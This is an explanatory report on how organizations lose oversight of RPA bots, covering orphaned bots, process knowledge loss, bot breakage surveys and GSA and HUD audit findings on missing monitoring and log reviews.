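People tend to call any neglected bot "orphaned", a word that covers three different conditions. The bot may have no owner, an owner on record who does nothing about it, or a willing owner who can't see what it is doing.

HUD OIG did not describe any bot without an owner. Some office was responsible for the HUD program at every point, and most of the 14 bots had users who could answer questions about them. The closest case was the access left over from the abandoned testing project. It served no purpose, and nobody was watching it.

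The information office was closer to an owner in name only. It was formally responsible for the bots, but the two employees supposed to carry out that responsibility had neither the time nor the training. Automatic reassignment can also create such owners. In Microsoft's system for AI agents, for example, a departing sponsor's role passes to that person's manager.

The federal *Digital Worker Identity Playbook* offers a partial remedy. It recommends that the sponsor be a federal employee, although the custodian may be a contractor, and that the sponsor name a backup custodian. The sponsor and custodian should both confirm every year that they accept responsibility, or every six months if the bot could do critical harm. This at least ensures that whoever confirms knows the bot exists. But if the sponsor leaves a month after a yearly confirmation, the next one may be 11 months away.

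These steps don't apply to low-impact bots, which would include many ordinary ones. Under the playbook, an agency scores each bot on six factors. At a federal agency, the invoice bot would get 10 points for running unattended, 5 for handling routine operational data, 5 for using only the internal network, 5 for affecting internal business that isn't critical, 10 for having a standard account, and none for acting on its own insights, which it doesn't do. Its total would be 35, the highest score that still counts as low impact. The agency would not need to give the bot a sponsor or a custodian unless its own policy required an identity for every bot. If the bot also fetched invoices from a supplier's website, it would get 5 more points for using the internet and would need both a sponsor and a custodian.

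Under GSA's rules, custodians had to review their bots' activity logs every week, but the agency had never given them access to the logs, according to GSA OIG's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024). The university had a milder version of this problem. The reporting module for its RPA software cost extra, so the university tracked its bot through the traces the bot left in the student records system, which were neither detailed nor very accurate.

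Each condition needs a different remedy. Naming a new custodian would not have helped at GSA, where the existing ones couldn't open the logs. HUD needed to store its logs and also give someone time to read them. HUD OIG recommended that HUD capture and monitor its logs, and also asked for a plan that matched the program's goals to its staff and money. HUD did not dispute the recommendations.

GSA also had the reverse of the orphaned bot problem, with people keeping their access after their bots were retired. By December 2022 it had retired 24 bots, to which it had assigned 56 custodians. GSA OIG found that 55 of them kept their access for longer than the 14 days that the auditors took as GSA's limit, and eight still had it at the time of the audit. The bots' 13 developers had all kept their access too. Some records of access removal did not name the custodians, so it was hard to tell who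 still had access. GSA had not considered how to retire bots when it set up the program. Although these bots had more than two custodians each on average, none of the custodians or developers was responsible for making sure that access ended.

### How common orphaned bots are

Measured rates of orphaned bots are hard to find, and most of the general claims come from companies that sell a remedy. Blueprint's *5 Reasons Why You Should Assess Your Bots* advertises a scan of a company's bots, saying that RPA programs have lost all visibility into what they own, but it gives no rate. Elsewhere, Blueprint mentions a client whose developers spend 30 percent of their time trying to work out what their bots do, because nobody had documented them. That is believable, and would make every handover slow, but the figure is one client's impression, reported by a company with a commercial interest in the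 problem.

SailPoint, which sells software for managing accounts and access, has surveyed companies about machine identities that lack owners. The term covers both bots and service accounts, which programs use to connect to one another. A company may have far more service accounts than bots, so even an exact figure for machine identities without owners would not show how many bots lack them.

The public audits provide firmer numbers, but they measure other things. Five of the 14 bots on HUD's list were not in use, which is a 36 percent error rate for the list. GSA's figures describe access to bots it had already retired. Both are also US government agencies, and a bank with a large robotics team may do better or worse.

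To measure directly how often bots lose the people responsible for them, an auditor could go through the accounts and scheduled jobs on a company's systems, identify the bots, and look up the listed owner of each one. The auditor would then check whether that person still works there, ask whether they accept responsibility for the bot, and have them open its latest log. If the listed owner has left and nobody has taken over, the bot has no owner. If the listed owner didn't know about the bot, it has an owner in name only. If the owner knows about the bot but can't open the log, the company needs to fix their access.

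## Loss of knowledge about the automated work

Suppose the invoice bot does have an owner, who accepts the job and can open the log. One morning the log shows that the bot entered 400 invoices overnight and sent nine to a person for review. To check the 400 entries, the owner has to know things that aren't in the log, such as the fact that one supplier sends a corrected invoice every quarter, which replaces the original instead of adding to it. The clerk who used to type in the invoices knew this but moved to another department two years ago, and the team no longer talks about invoices because the bot handles them. As a result, the owner can confirm little more than that the bot ran.

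Deskilling is an individual's loss of skill, while process knowledge loss is an organization's loss of understanding of a process after bots take it over. Either can happen without the other. If the clerk forgets about the corrected invoices but a colleague remembers, the clerk has lost a skill but the company still has the knowledge. If the clerk remembers but nobody thinks to ask, the accounts payable team can no longer judge its bot, even though the clerk still has the skill.

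Office work may be especially easy to forget. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites research showing that unused skills fade faster for tasks that are cognitive or demand accuracy than for physical ones. Airline pilots who rely on cockpit automation, for instance, retain their skill at handling the controls better than the thinking skills they need for manual flight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends this concern to people who rely on AI agents.

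### An accounting firm without its software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the most detailed case, an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees, under the pseudonym AccComp. One of the firm's services was to keep track of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, machinery and cars. Accountants spread the cost of each asset over several years, which is called depreciation. In AccComp's country, the depreciation rules for a company's accounts differ from those for its taxes. If a client writes off €10,000 of a machine's cost in its accounts and €25,000 for tax, somebody has to track the €15,000 difference from year to year. Mistakes can build up for years and become hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn mainly by doing the work.

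In 2008 AccComp introduced software that did nearly all of the work of accounting for fixed assets. The accountants entered the price of each asset and chose a depreciation method. The software then calculated the depreciation, produced a report that looked like the tax office's own form, and suggested answers to questions the tax office might ask. The vendor updated the software whenever the law changed. The program took over rule-based office work much as a bot does, though it did its own calculations instead of operating other programs through their screens.

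AccComp took some precautions. It appointed one accountant as the "key user", who attended outside training and then taught the others. The software could also explain its calculations. But the accountants seldom looked at the explanations, and one of them recalled not paying attention during the internal training because the software already did everything being taught. Another copied the suggested answers into replies to the tax office without thinking much about them. The accountants were legally responsible for the reports but submitted them without real checks. For years this caused no trouble. Errors had been frequent before, but now the tax office rarely needed to contact the company.

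In 2015 the firm's managers decided to withdraw the software because they wanted one central system for all accounting. They didn't realize how much the accountants depended on the old software. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to Excel. The key user, who disliked the decision, soon left. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began to ask about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had recorded the differences between the two kinds of depreciation. The old software had done this automatically, and the accountants hadn't known that anyone needed to do it. AccComp had to bring in consultants from the old software's vendor to trace the missing amounts and correct the tax reports.

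The old software apparently never left out these entries. If it had, the accountants would probably have missed the error, since they didn't notice when they made it themselves. When the key user left, the firm's deskilling also became process knowledge loss. Most of the accountants had already lost their skills or never fully acquired them, but until then the firm had still employed someone who understood the work.

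The accountants rebuilt their skills slowly. They studied old client files and tried to work out the software's logic from its spreadsheets. They also read the law, consulted colleagues in other departments and wrote manuals. This time, managers made training compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the decision to withdraw the software, skills were clearly improving, and the firm then tried again to automate the more repetitive steps.

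*What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024) reports that the accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and thought complacency had caught his team off guard. Seven years of faster work with fewer errors may well have been worth the disruption, much of which came from removing the software without first retraining anyone. But his argument doesn't settle the problem of responsibility, because by the end accountants were answering for reports they could not have checked properly.

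The study draws on 25 interviews with 16 people. Thirteen of them worked at AccComp, and only four had experienced the loss of skill themselves. The researchers discovered the problem by chance in 2016, so they had to rely on people's memories of earlier years and could not measure how anyone's skills had changed. Two other publications cover the same firm, so the three amount to one case. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) had already described the firm, and *Implementation of Automation as Distributed Cognition in Knowledge Work Organizations* (Asatiani, Penttinen and colleagues, 2019) compared it with two other companies.

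### How reliance feeds on itself

Asatiani and colleagues distinguish between executing a task and controlling it. Control requires a person to understand the steps, maintain the necessary skills and be able to verify the result. AccComp meant to hand only execution to the software and leave control with its accountants. But the software also kept up with the law and helped verify its own reports, so the accountants gradually gave up control as well.

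Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain this with a feedback loop. People can make a tedious task less of a burden by getting better at it, which takes long practice, or by giving it to software, which helps immediately. If the software works well, they become complacent. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) defines automation complacency as expecting technology to work without knowing whether it will. Complacent employees pay less attention to what the software is doing, stop keeping up with the rules and stop checking the results. Their skills decline, so doing the task themselves would be harder than before, which gives them another reason to leave it to the software.

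Managers can contribute to a similar loop. When the software improves the firm's performance, they see no need to insist on training, and employees' skills decline further. At AccComp, managers encouraged most accountants to attend outside courses but did not require it, and nobody assessed what the accountants knew about fixed assets.

If this model is right, the most reliable automation is the most likely to make people forget how the work is done, because it rarely fails in a way that would make them examine it. Explanations from the software may help less than expected. AccComp's accountants rarely used the explanation function, but the researchers thought it had reassured them and so made them more willing to rely on the software.

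The researchers built the model to fit one firm, then showed it to professional accountants, who found it understandable and relevant to their own work. This makes the model a plausible explanation, but doesn't establish how quickly skills fade or how often the loop occurs elsewhere. The model may also fit bots less well. AccComp's vendor kept the software up to date, but an organization with its own bots has to change their rules itself, so someone there must at least understand each change.

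### Ten factors in process knowledge loss

*Is RPA Causing Process Knowledge Loss?* (Mirispelakotuwa, Syed and Wynn, 2023) examined the loss of an organization's knowledge rather than an individual's skill. The researchers reviewed 51 articles and found many that mentioned the problem but none devoted to it. They then interviewed seven RPA experts from health care, education, insurance, local government and IT consulting, and identified ten factors related to this loss.

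Four of these factors make the loss worse. Employees who leave take their knowledge of the process with them. Others hide what they know because they fear that a bot will replace them once they have explained their job, so the bot's builders get an incomplete account from the beginning. Automation complacency has the same effect as it did at AccComp, and a project manager in insurance had seen employees take less responsibility because they assumed the bot was doing the job. The fourth factor, continuous redesign of the process, emerged only from the interviews. One interviewee described a new security regulation that required a card number as well as a driving license number for an identity check. When a developer changes the bot to meet such a rule, employees who no longer carry out the check may never hear about it. They may then judge the bot by an outdated version of the process, which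 could be worse than not remembering the process at all.

Three factors reduce the loss. Senior managers can set standards for documentation, order audits of what employees know and require training when a bot goes live. Organizations can keep process experts, who train newcomers and help developers understand the work. They can also combine RPA with business process management, the practice of mapping and improving whole processes. This combination keeps business staff involved after the developers hand over the bot.

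Redeployment, governance and the division of tasks between people and bots can each preserve knowledge or erode it. The literature mostly treats redeployment as an advantage, since former clerks stay in the organization and can supervise bots. The interviewees saw more danger in it, because after several rounds of moves the business unit may have nobody who knows the whole process. Governance preserves knowledge if a center of excellence makes developers document every change, but a central team may respond slowly when a local unit needs that knowledge. When people and bots share a process, the bot's workflow preserves the steps it performs, but employees see only fragments of the process. Mirispelakotuwa and colleagues considered this division especially important. Their interviewees had seen knowledge disappear both where bots carried out a whole process and where they did only part.

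The interviews also produced a rough estimate of how long it takes people to forget a process. An automation architect in health care said that people who leave everything to a bot forget the process "within six months or a span of one year". A developer in education had asked a business team about one of its tasks and learned that nobody there had done it for two years.

The interviewees mostly build bots or manage automation projects, and they are largely giving their impressions of what other people have forgotten. The researchers also sorted the interviews under the nine factors they had already found in the literature, so it isn't surprising that the interviews confirmed all nine. The list is still changing. *Unveiling Dynamics Between Robotic Process Automation and Process Knowledge Loss* (Mirispelakotuwa, 2025), which followed a later review, again counts ten factors but replaces continuous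 redesign and business process management with resistance to learning and IT outsourcing.

### Quick fixes and exceptions

Accountants and auditors have reported the same problem. *The Dark Side of Robotic Process Automation (RPA)* (Eulerich, Waddoups and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with "multiple professionals" and identifies five challenges. One is that employees who rely on bots may forget how to do the work manually, according to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*. Bots are also so easy to set up that they create control and security problems, and organizations underestimate their true cost, including maintenance. Organizations struggle to keep central control while letting their units innovate, and they use bots as a "quick-fix Band-Aid" when they should repair the underlying system. The interviews don't show how common these problems are.

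Quick fixes and forgetting can make each other worse. The invoice bot exists because nobody connected the mailbox to the accounting system. While it works, the company has little reason to connect them. When the bot fails or the company replaces it, somebody has to know what a correct entry looks like, and fewer people know this the longer the bot has been in use. The company may then keep the bot because nobody can specify what should replace it.

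Some of the knowledge that seems to have been lost through automation may never have existed. In 2016 KAS Bank, a Dutch bank that serves institutional investors, began using bots for work that many employees had done in Excel for more than a decade. By the time Oshri and Plugge (2021) studied the bank, five bots had taken over 20 processes. *What Do You See in Your Bot?*, which draws on their interviews with 15 people there, reports that employees had known their own steps but not the process as a whole, so the team building the bots had trouble finding out how it worked from beginning to end.

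The bots did change what employees could see. Employees had previously judged the quality of the data and filled in every field. Now they received lists of exceptions, which were transactions a bot could not complete because something was missing or wrong, such as letters in a field meant for numbers. Employees had to repair these with little view of the original data. Some traced the causes and helped redesign the process, while others found the work discouraging and looked for different jobs.

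Handling exceptions should slow forgetting because it keeps people in regular contact with the process, but it gives them practice only with problems that the bot can detect. A programmer at KAS Bank said that a bot had to be able to handle 2,000 transactions a week and that 20 percent had been exceptions in a trial. At that rate, employees would repair 400 transactions a week and get no practice in finding errors among the other 1,600. They were also supposed to check the bots' reports before clients received them, which requires finding errors that the bots did not detect.

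### Whether the bot's rules preserve the knowledge

Automation may preserve process knowledge better than people do. Somebody had to write down every step to build the invoice bot. The code remains when employees forget steps or leave for another company, and it shows what the bot is set up to do, whereas an old office manual may describe what people did years ago. Asatiani and colleagues observe that coding a task for RPA spares employees the tedious work of documenting it separately, because the script serves as a record and another bot may be able to run it. A project lead in insurance told Mirispelakotuwa and colleagues that knowledge would not be lost when experts left, because the team had already documented it.

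This is partly right. The same interview study found that organizations that use RPA keep some of their process knowledge, as Mirispelakotuwa later pointed out. *Is RPA-Related Process Knowledge Loss Real?* (Mirispelakotuwa, Syed and Wynn, 2024), a case study of a clothing manufacturer, divides process knowledge into three types, which helps show which part they keep. Coordination knowledge is about the order of the steps, contextual knowledge is about the circumstances that affect them, and experiential knowledge is what people learn from doing the work. A bot's rules record the order of the steps very well. They record circumstances only where the builder turned them into conditions, and they contain little of what a clerk learned from handling thousands of invoices.

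Suppose one of the invoice bot's rules sends every bill above €5,000 to a person. The company may have chosen that limit because of an insurance policy, a past fraud or the signing authority of a manager who has since retired. The code would be the same in each case, so a new owner can use it to check that the bot follows the rule, but not to decide whether the rule is still needed or €5,000 is still the right amount. The code also won't include any check that the clerk made from habit and never mentioned to the developer.

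Written reasons would help, and the process design document could include them. But these documents can be incomplete, as several of HUD's were. The experts whom Mirispelakotuwa and colleagues interviewed also disagreed about how much process knowledge people can write down. A consultant in local government thought some of it remains only in people's heads. The insurance project manager valued documentation but said it couldn't match hands-on experience.

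Two companies tried to recover or share knowledge from such records, with limited success. A Nordic telecommunications company collected the rulebooks, algorithms and process designs of its RPA projects in a central repository. Asatiani and colleagues found that much of this material didn't meet the immediate needs of local projects, and that the central team and the local units communicated poorly. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because units in other countries were trying to reuse the rules for their own processes, which is harder than understanding a bot they already run.

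AccComp is a closer test, because its accountants were trying to understand work they had once been responsible for. They resolved some fairly simple cases by studying the old software's files and spreadsheets. For the rest, they needed the tax law, their colleagues and formal training. They would have got further if they could have read the program's rules directly, as a company can with its own bots. Even then, they would have needed to know the law to tell whether the rules were right.

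## Breakage and the work of maintenance

A company that understands its bot's rules perfectly may still have to repair the bot, because the bot depends on screens, passwords and documents that other people change. Somebody has to find out what changed, fix the bot and catch up on the work it missed. In a small team, the same person is also supposed to check the bots that seem to be running well.

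### Why bots break

Before the invoice bot can type an invoice number, it has to find the right field. Its script might look for a text box with a certain internal name inside a certain panel of the window. If the accounting system's developers rename the box, turn it into another kind of field or move it to another panel, the script may no longer find it. A clerk might not notice the new name. *Adaptive Automation* (2015), a paper on software testing, gives these three changes as common reasons for the failure of test scripts, which operate programs through their screens much as bots do. A slow page can have the same effect, because the script looks for the field before the field has loaded. *UFO2* (2025), which describes an AI system for operating desktop programs, adds reordered buttons and relabeled menus to these causes of failure.

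Bots can also break when the screen layout stays the same, because a password expires, someone moves a folder, or the disk fills up. Digital Workforce, an RPA services company, also mentions new versions of the RPA software and security patches to the operating system in its *Webinar* on maintenance. The documents a bot reads can change too. A supplier may start billing in another currency or send a form the bot's builder never saw.

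The company's own rules also change. Suppose a person must review every invoice above €5,000, and the company lowers that limit to €3,000 but nobody tells the developer. The bot will keep entering €4,000 invoices without review, which now breaks the company's rules even though no program has malfunctioned.

### Bots that stop and bots that carry on

If the bot can't log in, it stops. By mid-morning the accounts payable team notices that the system has no new invoices, and somebody calls the developer. The team loses some time, but they know about the failure.

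Now suppose a supplier redesigns its invoices and prints the customer number where the invoice number used to be. The bot copies the customer number as the invoice number. The supplier exists and the amount matches the purchase order, so the invoice passes both the bot's rules. The log records a success, and people may discover the error only when the supplier can't match a payment to an invoice.

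Whether a bot stops or carries on after an error depends partly on how its builder handled errors. *Adaptive Automation* describes two common settings for test scripts that can't find an item on the screen. One abandons the whole test, and the other marks the step as failed and tries the next one, which will probably fail too. With an office bot, the result could be worse if the next step succeeded. For example, a bot that failed to open a blank form might paste the new invoice over the previous one.

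Builders have good reason to let a bot continue after an error. *A systematic literature review on Robotic Process Automation security* (2022) recommends that a bot that fails on the second item in its queue should log the error and go on to the third. Otherwise one bad invoice could hold up 399 good ones. But without a stoppage to alert people to the error, somebody has to read the log to find it.

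A careful reader of the log can still miss an error if the bot records it as a success. In *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) tested a script that downloaded mammography and breast ultrasound reports from a laboratory's web portal. They wrote it in a general-purpose programming language instead of using a commercial RPA product, but it worked through the portal's pages as a bot would. It processed 69 patients twice, a week apart. Four had no active registration at the laboratory. For the other 65, the script had a perfect score on logging in, finding the patient and downloading every expected report.

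The script also downloaded five documents it should have left alone, out of 147 in total. None of the three scores fell, because they measured only whether the expected reports had arrived. The researchers first suspected the browser window size on the cloud server, but they found in the logs that the script sometimes chose the wrong frame on a page, because it tended to pick the largest one, or read a frame that was still loading. After they fixed this, they saw no more such errors.

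The team could count the errors because it knew which reports the script was supposed to collect. A company rarely has such a list, so it would have to check a sample by hand. Five errors in 147 documents is a rate of 3.4 percent. Someone who checked 20 of the documents at random would have about an even chance of finding at least one error.

### Three surveys of broken bots

Three software companies have published surveys on how often bots break, and all three sold products that competed with the bots their respondents used. Tricentis, which sells software for testing and RPA, commissioned Forrester Consulting to do the research and announced the results in *RPA Reality Check*. Pegasystems (Pega), which sells software for managing whole business processes, published its *Survey* (2019) under its own name. Robocorp (2022) sells what it calls "Gen2 RPA".

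| Survey | Respondents | Breakage reported |
|---|---|---|
| Forrester for Tricentis, commissioned November 2019 | 271 US decision makers at enterprises with RPA | 45 percent dealt with broken bots weekly or more often |
| Pega, published September 2019 | 509 decision makers in six countries, at companies with revenue of at least $100 million | 87 percent had some level of bot failures |
| Robocorp, conducted May 2022 | RPA users, specifically IT teams (the announcement gives no number) | 69 percent had broken bots at least once a week |

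The size of the Forrester sample comes from QA Financial, a trade publication, and the date from Naviant's *Centralized Automation, Resiliency, and Low-Maintenance Bots Pave the Way to RPA Success*.

Pega's 87 percent looks the most alarming but is the least informative, because it has no time period. It combines the 44 percent who described the amount of breakage as small, the 37 percent who called it moderate and the 6 percent who called it quite large. The other two surveys both used a one-week period, but their respondents differed. An IT team that repairs bots will hear about breaks that never reach a senior manager, so some of the difference between 45 and 69 percent may come from who answered.

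Each sponsor also reported the problem that its product was meant to solve. Tricentis promoted automation with little or no code, and reported that firms whose bots relied heavily on scripts suffered more when the bots broke. Robocorp's *The State of RPA 2022* (2022) says the results "validated many of our assumptions" and then recommends the company's own software. Pega's chief technology officer called bots "band-aids" over bad processes and advised customers to combine them with the kind of software that Pega sells.

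Still, Pega's respondents mostly liked their bots. 67 percent found them more effective than expected, and 8 percent found them less effective. Two thirds thought the bots had brought more value than expected, while 13 percent were disappointed. But 41 percent said that managing the bots took more time and resources than expected. A bot can save a great deal of work and still need more looking after than its owner planned for. Pega recommended bots for the short run, so it had no reason to make them look useless.

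Respondents expected a bot to last about three years, but their automation programs were on average only 1.8 years old. Many were therefore guessing about the later years, when the builder is more likely to have left and the software the bot uses has had more time to change.

### How the number of bots changes the result

A company with many bots will have a broken one more often than a company with few, even if the bots are equally reliable. Suppose that each bot has a probability p of breaking in a given week and that the breaks are independent. The probability that at least one of N bots breaks is then:

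1 − (1 − p)^N

If each bot independently has a 1 percent chance of breaking in a given week, the chance that at least one breaks that week is about 10 percent for a company with 10 bots, 39 percent for one with 50 and 63 percent for one with 100. The bots are equally reliable in all three cases, but the company with 100 would report broken bots in most weeks, and the company with 10 in only about five weeks a year.

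The calculation also works backwards, from a firm's rate of breakage to each bot's. If we treat the 45 percent in the Tricentis survey as a typical firm's chance of a break in any given week, each bot at a firm with 10 bots has a weekly chance of about 6 percent. At a firm with 100 bots, the chance is about 0.6 percent. The survey result is therefore compatible with bots that break several times a year and with bots that go for years without breaking.

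Evidence on the size of the firms' programs doesn't settle which is closer. *Forrester's Surprising Discovery About Robotic Process Automation* (Ariola, 2022), a sponsored article by the head of Tricentis's RPA business, cited estimates that most organizations with RPA had fewer than 10 bots. But in a different survey, which CIO Dive covered, almost half the respondents deployed 100 or more bots in 2022. If programs grew between the first survey and Robocorp's, growth alone could explain the higher figure. If each bot had a 1 percent chance of breaking in a given week, a firm's chance of at least one break that week would rise from 45 to 69 percent as it expanded from about 60 bots to about 117.

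Bots often share the programs they depend on, so the assumption that they break independently is too simple. An update to the accounting system can simultaneously break every bot that uses it. For a given p, this makes weeks without any breaks more common, but in the bad weeks staff have to deal with many breaks at once.

Surveys could avoid the problem by asking for the number of breaks per bot, but many respondents might not be able to answer. According to Tricentis, most firms in its survey didn't know the total scale and costs of their RPA programs. None of the surveys could include errors that nobody had noticed.

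### How repairs crowd out review

QA Financial reported that broken bots in the Tricentis survey usually took a day to fix. In Robocorp's survey, 41 percent said a repair took more than five hours, and 48 percent of respondents in finance reported repairs of 24 hours or more. These figures may include time spent waiting for a password or a test environment, so they don't directly measure hours of work.

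Suppose one employee looks after 100 bots, and each repair takes a full day. If 1 percent of the bots break each week, repairs take one day and leave four for reading logs and checking samples. If 5 percent break, repairs fill the whole week. The company could still say that someone was responsible for reviewing its bots, but that person would have no time to do it.

Repairs are likely to take priority over reviews even when employees have some time left. When a bot stops, the people who need its output complain, but when an employee puts off reviewing a bot that seems to be working, nobody complains and usually nothing happens that week. Employees therefore attend to the bots that stop and overlook a bot that keeps running but enters customer numbers as invoice numbers.

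The evidence that maintenance displaced reviews is indirect, because none of the surveys asked how much time staff spent on review. Mika Vainio-Mattila, a co-founder of Digital Workforce, said in The Enterprisers Project's *When Robotic Process Automation (RPA) bots break* that bots by nature need more maintenance than traditional IT systems. He sells that maintenance, but the RPA team at the Norwegian bank also needed more of it than expected. Průcha (2023), in *Towards Discovering Erratic Behavior in Robotic Process Automation with Statistical Process Control*, wrote that organizations very often spend more time maintaining bots than automating further processes. If maintenance can displace even new bots, which managers want, it can probably displace reviews too.

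Repairs can take longer when the people maintaining a bot did not build it, because they may have to work out what it does before they can find out what went wrong. QA Financial reported that, in the Tricentis survey, contractors often built the bots, while technical staff in the business units usually maintained them.

While a bot is out of action, employees have to do its work by hand. This takes time away from their other duties, including any checking of bots, but it gives them some practice at that work.

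### Finding erratic bots by their timing

Průcha thought that once a company has more than about a hundred automated processes, people can no longer pick out the troublesome ones unaided. He proposed looking for bots whose processing times vary too much. The idea comes from statistical process control, a set of methods factories use to notice when a machine is drifting from its normal performance. A bot follows precise instructions, but bad data, unusual cases and slow systems still make its processing time vary from one invoice to the next.

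The coefficient of mean deviation tracked success rates better than the other measures he tried. It is the average distance between each case's processing time and the mean, divided by the mean. If three invoices take 50, 60 and 70 seconds, the mean is 60, the average distance is 6.7 and the coefficient is 0.11. If they take 20, 60 and 100 seconds, the mean is the same but the coefficient is 0.44. Dividing by the mean makes it possible to compare a quick bot with a slow one.

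Průcha calculated this for 12 processes with 90 to 1,650 cases each, ten at banks and two in human resources. Its correlation with the success rate was −0.91, so processes with more variable times tended to fail more often.

That result depends heavily on a few very bad processes. Two of the 12 succeeded in only 5 and 19 percent of cases, which is easy to notice without a new statistic. Among the eight that succeeded more than 80 percent of the time, the correlation in the published figures is only about −0.43. The process with a perfect success rate had more variable times than five of the processes with failures. Ten of the 12 had also only recently gone live, so the study shows little about whether the method would detect an old bot that was slowly getting worse.

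Factories usually set control limits, upper and lower bounds that trigger an investigation when a measurement crosses them. Průcha argued that most business processes have no agreed standards for setting such limits, and he did not propose a coefficient at which a company should step in. He did count unusual cases in two ways. The first counts cases outside the fences of a box plot, which extend beyond the middle half of the data by one and a half times its width on each side. If the middle half of invoices take between 55 and 65 seconds, the fences are at 40 and 80 seconds. The second counts every case more than one standard deviation from the mean. That is too strict for an alarm, since about a third of cases in a bell curve fall outside this range. In the process with the perfect success rate, 33 percent of cases fell outside it.

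The number of cases beyond the fences had almost no relation to the success rate. According to Průcha, this is because a process with many errors tends to end at the same point in every run, so few of its times are unusual. A bot that always fails at the login screen, for example, can have very regular times.

Similarly, the method would miss silent errors, because copying a customer number takes as long as copying an invoice number. Průcha also tested his measure against the success rate, the share of cases that the bot processed successfully, but a bot that enters the wrong number without an error message would normally count as successful. The method could also raise a false alarm when a server is slow at the end of the month. It is best suited to deciding which bots a developer should look at first, and it is easy to apply because it needs only the start and end times of each case.

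More detailed logs could help the developer. According to *Hierarchical Anomaly Detection and SHAP-Based Root-Cause Attribution for Robotic Process Automation Workflows* (2026), most existing tools summarize data for a whole run, which makes it hard to tell where a problem came from.

### Making bots easier to maintain

Companies can also try to prevent breaks, and the study of four Dutch organizations that produced 11 guidelines for maintainable RPA describes several ways to do so. One is to arrange for software suppliers to give advance notice of updates. A bank in the study had two months' notice from some suppliers, enough time to adapt and test its bots. It often couldn't get such an agreement for external websites, which their owners can change at any time.

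Another guideline is to build bots from shared modules. If ten bots use the same module to log in to the accounting system, a developer can repair all ten by changing that module once. But a mistake in the module also affects all ten. The researchers recommended checks during development as well as a review before launch, so that reviewers don't discover all the problems at the end. At Rabobank, a large Dutch bank, a coordinator from the center of excellence followed each business unit's development work for this purpose.

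The researchers also advised business units to consult software architects before automating a process. An architect may conclude that the company should connect the two systems properly, which would leave no bot to maintain, or use a bot only until a permanent connection is ready.

These guidelines are based on expert opinion. Sixteen experts, mostly academics, answered the first round of a survey, and nine answered the second. The researchers accepted a statement if more than 70 percent of the experts rated it within the same three neighboring points on a nine-point scale. Some guidelines had 78 percent agreement, which meant seven of nine people. Nobody compared how often bots broke in organizations that did and didn't follow the guidelines.

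None of the 11 guidelines includes checking a bot's output after launch. Elsewhere in the study, the researchers did recommend continuous monitoring, and mentioned an organization with more than a thousand bots that staffed a control room day and night. Control room staff can restart a stopped bot, but someone would have to compare the bot's entries with the invoices to find the wrong invoice numbers.

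## Required checks that were not carried out

An organization can make review compulsory to try to stop repairs from crowding it out. GSA's security policy for bots required baseline monitoring, weekly log reviews and a yearly review of every bot. In August 2024 the agency's inspector general, GSA OIG, reported that GSA had not completed any of these checks and had dropped the requirements during the audit.

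GSA should have been better placed than most agencies to follow such rules. Its chief financial officer chaired the Federal RPA Community of Practice, and by December 2022 the agency had 119 active bots.

### What the auditors examined

The audit ran from October 2022 to March 2024. Two groups at GSA were building and running bots, one in the IT office for that office's use and one under the chief financial officer for the rest of GSA. The auditors compared the program's practice with GSA's security policy for bots, mainly the March 2020 version. They interviewed the chief information security officer and the program's managers and staff, and watched demonstrations of the systems.

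The auditors also picked 20 of the 119 active bots and identified the 16 systems those bots used. They chose the bots by judgment rather than at random, so GSA OIG warned that the results don't extend to all 21 agency systems of this kind that bots used.

The warning applies only to the findings about those systems' security plans. The findings on monitoring came from the managers and staff who ran the program and covered the whole program. For the findings on access to retired bots, the auditors analyzed the records of all 24 bots GSA had retired by December 2022.

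The audit tested compliance. Nobody checked the bots' entries against the original documents, and GSA OIG reported no damage caused by a bot. The findings show that GSA lacked certain ways of noticing errors, but not how many errors there were.

### Three kinds of monitoring

Baseline monitoring compares a bot's activity with what it normally does. If the invoice bot usually opens about 400 messages a night and one night opens 40,000, somebody should get an alert, because the bot might be stuck in a loop or an intruder might be using its account. GSA's version was supposed to warn managers when a bot accessed, read, wrote or moved more data than it was authorized to, but the program never developed this ability.

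Such an alert would not catch a bot that processes the usual 400 invoices but gets the numbers wrong. The weekly log reviews were supposed to help find errors in a bot's logic or processing, but GSA had never given the bot custodians access to the logs. A custodian who ran the same bot from March 2020 to February 2023 should have reviewed its log about 150 times. The first attempt would have failed, so either no custodian tried, or some did and nobody fixed the problem.

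The annual review was the broadest check. Staff were supposed to examine each bot's security controls and activities and decide whether GSA should keep using it. The program did not complete these reviews, so nobody was in a position to notice that the other checks were also missing. For example, a reviewer who asked for a year of weekly log reviews would have discovered that there weren't any.

Managers and staff told the auditors that many of the policy's security requirements were unrealistic and should never have been in it. The manager in charge of security for the RPA systems said the program would remove or modify them. GSA's chief information security officer approved a revised policy, which GSA published in February 2023, four months after the audit began.

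GSA's revised policy eliminated the weekly log reviews but kept weaker versions of the other two checks, although GSA OIG wrote that it eliminated all three. In place of baseline monitoring, the developer of an unattended bot describes its expected behavior "where possible and practical", including how often it should run, for how long, and how many files it should read and write on average. The policy doesn't assign anyone to compare the bot's real activity with this description.

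The revised policy also keeps its "Bot Annual Review" sections, but the only yearly task they set for every bot is to review its privacy assessment. For complex bots, staff must also process any changes that could affect privacy or security. The full set of security documents needs a new review only when the authorization for the whole RPA platform expires. Under these rules, GSA could review the invoice bot's privacy assessment every year without asking whether accounts payable still uses the bot or whether its entries are correct.

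### Security plans that left out the bots

The policy also had a rule about the systems that bots log in to, each of which has a security plan describing how the agency protects it and what data flows in and out. If the invoice bot enters 400 records a night in the accounting system, the people who protect that system need to know. Otherwise they may mistake the bot's activity for an intrusion, as the security team at O2 did, or fail to consider what an intruder could do with the bot's account.

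GSA's policy required these plans to list every bot that used the system and the data flows involved. None of the 16 plans the auditors read met the requirement, and seven did not mention bots at all. Ten did not list or authorize the non-person entities, the network accounts under which unattended bots run.

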